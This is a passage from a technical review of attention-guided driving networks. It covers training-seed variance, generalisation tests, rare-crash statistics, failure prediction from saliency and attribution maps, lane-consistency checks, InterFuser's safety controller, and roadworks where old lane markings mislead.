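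The spread also depends on the method, as a comparison of robot-arm controllers shows. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested both the same trained network repeatedly and networks from different training runs. For one controller, four networks trained separately on the same 50 demonstrations succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts. For another controller, the differences between training runs were no larger than chance would explain.

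This affects the evidence for the attention loss. The 38-point gain in success for CIL++ was 4.3 standard errors, but that calculation included only luck in the test drives. If training luck adds a standard deviation of 10 points to each network, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{10^2+10^2+\frac{13.01^2}{3}+\frac{8.08^2}{3}}\approx 16.7$$

and the gain is 2.3 standard errors. Guidance probably still helped, particularly since it also helped with other amounts of data, but the single comparison is much less decisive than it looked.

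Behl and colleagues found that replacing the image with a segmentation greatly reduced the spread between training seeds. This is plausible because the segmentation removes differences in lighting and texture that only some networks might learn to rely on. A network with attention guidance still receives the full image, so the result may not apply to it. Robinet's 20 runs are more direct evidence, and they showed less spread in absolute error but not in squared error.

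### New weather and new towns

Porres and colleagues tested generalisation by adding one kind of weather at a time to the training data, with two hours of driving for each. The network trained with the attention loss on two kinds of weather performed similarly to the unguided network trained on all four. Each added kind of weather also increased the amount of data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied weather from the effect of more data.

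The new conditions were fairly similar to the training conditions. The training weather was clear noon, clear sunset, heavy rain at noon and wet roads at noon. The tests used soft rain at sunset and wet roads at sunset, which recombine the rain, wet roads and sunset light from training. Town02 was new to the networks trained in Town01, but both towns have single-lane roads. Porres and colleagues used Town05 to test the networks trained on the 55-hour set, but that set spans Town01 to Town06, so Town05 was apparently not new to those networks.

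When trained in only one kind of weather, the unguided network had a high infraction score because the car hardly moved. A safety measure that ignores progress can therefore give a stuck car a good score.

### Rare failures need very large tests

Average scores are also weak evidence about rare crashes, because even a large test may contain few of them. On nuScenes, *MOVER* compared versions of a planner by checking 15,357 planned positions against the recorded traffic. Two versions had 29 and 18 collisions, a reduction of 38 per cent, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time if the two were equally safe. With ten times as many checks and the same collision rates, the difference would be clear.

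Even if a network completes 220 independent routes without a crash, its true crash rate could be as high as 3/220, or 1.4 per cent per route, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Recorded driving is even less informative. Robinet's test set was about 24 minutes of motorway driving, and Aich and colleagues point out that real driving recordings are almost entirely uneventful. A lower average error on such recordings may come entirely from small corrections on easy frames.

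### Predicting PilotNet's errors from its saliency maps

If a network can't avoid every failure, a warning at the right moment would still let a human or a simpler system take over. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether saliency maps can provide one. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train PilotNet on 54,000 frames from one front camera. Use a weakly trained version, since a very accurate network makes too few errors to learn from.
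2. Compute a VisualBackProp map for each frame, and record the steering error.
3. Train a second network with PilotNet's architecture to predict the steering error from the map alone.
4. Count a failure as detected if the steering error exceeds five degrees and the second network predicts it.

As a baseline, they trained the second network on camera images instead of saliency maps.

| Steering-wheel angle | Failures detected from saliency map (%) | From camera image (%) |
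|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42 | 18 |
| 30–60° | 56 | 51 |
| 60–90° | 68 | 68 |

Saliency maps were much more useful in gentle bends but no better in sharp turns. PilotNet was least accurate in sharp turns, perhaps because it received no navigation command to indicate which way to go at an intersection. Raising an alarm at every large steering angle might also catch many of those failures, but Mohseni and colleagues did not test this.

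They also give no false-alarm rate, so the detection rates are hard to interpret. Suppose 500 of 10,000 frames are failures. A system that detects 42 per cent of them catches 210. If it also raises an alarm on a tenth of the other 9,500 frames, it produces 950 false alarms. Only 18 per cent of all its alarms are then correct, so a driver would soon ignore them.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes two other systems, which detect unusual inputs without learning from past errors. SelfOracle tries to reconstruct each camera image and treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious. ThirdEye calculates a suspicion score from attention maps, for instance by averaging their pixel values.

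Attention guidance could make such monitors better or worse. A distraction loss trains the network to keep its heatmap on the lane, so the heatmap may look normal even when the steering is wrong. But if a guided network rarely highlights anything else, a heatmap away from the lane would be a stronger sign of an error. Running Mohseni and colleagues' method on guided and unguided versions of PilotNet would show which effect is stronger.

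### Can attribution predict risk?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested a similar idea on three planners that use six cameras: UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD. Attribution means crediting parts of the input with the output, as a saliency map does. Their method measures what happens to the path when parts of the images disappear, so it takes the whole planner into account. For a set of image regions *S* out of all regions *V*, the score is

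$$F(S) = -\lambda_1\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2$$

Here ŷ is the original path, ŷ(S) is the path when the planner receives only the regions in *S*, and ŷ(V∖S) is the path without them. A set scores highly if it is enough to reproduce the original path and removing it changes the path a lot. The search ranks groups of neighbouring regions, then ranks the regions inside each group.

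Yang and colleagues summarise the resulting map with three statistics: how concentrated it is over all six images, how widely it spreads within each image, and how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. They measure concentration by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each pixel's share of the total. With four pixels, entropy is 1.39 when the shares are equal and 0.59 when they are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Yang and colleagues expected a planner to be at greater risk when it relied on a small part of the scene.

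The baseline predicts risk from how many nearby objects are visible, how spread out they are and how unevenly they are distributed across the cameras. The figures below are for scenes that Yang and colleagues did not use to fit the predictor. Each figure is the probability that a path with a collision gets a higher risk score than a path without one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Planner | Object layout | Attribution | Both |
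|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.605 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| UniAD | 0.552 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| GenAD | 0.599 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

Attribution contains information about risk that a simple description of the traffic doesn't, but it is still a weak warning signal. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest 10 per cent of samples, they caught 40 to 42 per cent of the samples with the largest path errors, four times as many as random flagging would, but about six in ten flags were wrong. Flagging 20 per cent caught 61 to 64 per cent, with almost seven in ten flags wrong.

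Maps from RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, gave weaker predictions, with scores between 0.642 and 0.728 when fitted and tested on the full dataset. RISE maps were also less faithful in tests that added or removed highlighted regions. This suggests that more faithful maps give better warnings, although two methods are not enough to establish it.

All the tests were open-loop on nuScenes, and a "collision" means that the planned path overlapped an object's recorded position. The method is also far too slow for a moving car, taking about three minutes per sample for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD.

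In these planners, concentrated attribution was a sign of risk, but attention guidance with a distraction loss is designed to concentrate the heatmap on thin lane lines. The result comes from comparing frames from the same planner, so it doesn't show that a planner with more concentrated attribution is worse overall. Still, an engineer would need a new alarm threshold after adding guidance, because the normal level of concentration would have changed.

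### Checking the path against the lane

A readable lane output allows a more direct warning. Suppose the planner also decodes the centre of its lane, and *c*(*x*) is how far to the left that centre lies at a distance *x* ahead. If *y*(*x*) is the planned position of the car's centre, the car stays between the lines as long as

$$|y(x)-c(x)| \le \frac{\text{lane width}-\text{car width}}{2}$$

For a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, the limit is 0.85 metres. Take the bend with the lorry in the right-hand lane, and let its radius be 200 metres. The lane centre is then at about *x*²/400. If the planner turns only half as sharply as it should, its path is *x*²/800:

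| Distance ahead (m) | Lane centre (m left) | Planned path (m left) | Gap to right-hand line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 2.25 | 1.13 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 2.00 | −1.15 |

The car would cross the line after 26 metres, so at 20 metres per second the check can raise the alarm 1.3 seconds before the crossing. Unlike attribution, the calculation takes almost no time.

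But if a shadow makes the shared encoder underestimate the bend, the lane output is also *x*²/800. The difference is then zero at every distance, so there is no alarm even though the car is heading for the lorry.

The check only measures the difference between the path's error and the lane's error. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the correlation between them is ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.71 metres if the errors are independent but only 0.22 metres if their correlation is 0.9, so most errors don't trigger the alarm.

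Guidance may make this problem worse, because it is meant to make the planner use the same lane features that the segmentation head uses. The more it succeeds, the more often both outputs will be wrong together. A separate segmentation network would be a better monitor, particularly with different training data or another sensor, but it would need extra computing time in the car. An alarm also doesn't indicate whether the lane or the path is wrong.

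### InterFuser: limiting speed with readable outputs

InterFuser goes further than an alarm and uses its readable outputs to limit what the car does. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, designed it for CARLA, with three cameras and a laser scanner. It has three outputs:

- a path of ten points
- a map of the area ahead, in cells of one square metre, with the probability that each cell contains an object and the object's size, direction and speed
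- the state of the traffic light, and whether there is a stop sign or an intersection

A tracker follows the objects on the map and predicts where they will move. A separate safety controller then calculates how far the car can safely travel and sets its speed accordingly. If the traffic light is not green or there is a stop sign ahead, the controller makes an emergency stop.

If a pedestrian's exact position is uncertain, the network may spread the probability over several cells, leaving all of them below the normal threshold. The controller therefore also accepts a cell with a lower probability if that probability is the highest in its neighbourhood. This detects the pedestrian without counting the same person several times.

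InterFuser's controller does not correct the steering, which follows the first two points of the path. The map contains objects but no lane markings. In the bend, InterFuser might slow down as it drifted towards the lorry, but the controller would not steer it back between the lines. UniAD's final calculation, by contrast, moves the path away from occupied cells.

Shao and colleagues report that InterFuser ranked first on the public CARLA leaderboard in 2022. That ranking reflects the whole system, including its sensors and encoder, so it doesn't show how much the safety controller contributed. All three outputs share one transformer encoder, so if the encoder fails to detect a pedestrian, the controller may not brake.

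### When the lane markings are a bad guide

All of these methods assume that the markings are visible and correct, which is often untrue at roadworks. *WorkDrive* (2026) explains that cones, barrels and arrow boards change where a car can drive, so what a planner has learnt from ordinary roads no longer applies. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of regional driving situations, includes a scene from China where the old lane markings are still visible beside the cones and the correct action is to follow the temporary markings. *WZPlanner* (2026) describes safe driving through roadworks as an open problem.

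A lane-only mask can make training worse on roads where cones override the old lane paint. Suppose a network correctly follows the cones, with three-quarters of its heatmap on them and a quarter on the old paint. If the mask marks the old paint, D is 0.75, and the penalty trains the network to respond less to the cones, although the steering loss opposes this. The six classes in the CIL++ mask don't include cones either.

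The run-time check would also fail here, because it would raise an alarm when a correct path crosses an old line. If the car then steered back into the old lane, it could hit the cones or the workers behind them. Using such an alarm to slow the car or ask for help is safer than using it to steer.

Drivers also cross valid markings, for example to pass a broken-down lorry. Attention guidance doesn't prevent this, because a driver who crosses a line still has reason to look at it. But a lane-only mask penalises attention to oncoming traffic, which matters more at that moment. The run-time check needs an explicit exception for lane changes and obstacles, similar to the exemptions in SUPER-AD and EPDMS.

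In snow, the mask may be empty. The distraction loss is then 1 for any heatmap, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't affect training. An empty mask is better than a wrong target, but training on clear roads may already have weakened the network's response to kerbs, barriers and tyre tracks, which it needs when snow covers the paint. A mask of the whole road area, like the one Maanpää and colleagues used on snowy and gravel roads, might be a better guide.

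Faint paint or an unfamiliar road can also make the segmentation network fail. Porres and colleagues show an example in which a network trained only in Town01 did not detect the lanes in Town03. An attention loss based on such predicted masks would pass the error on to the driving network.

*WorkDrive* describes ROADWork, a collection of 4,375 videos from 18 cities that includes lane attributes and the paths the vehicles took. A researcher could use it to test guidance on real roadworks by comparing guided and unguided planners on the scenes where the recorded path crosses an old marking.
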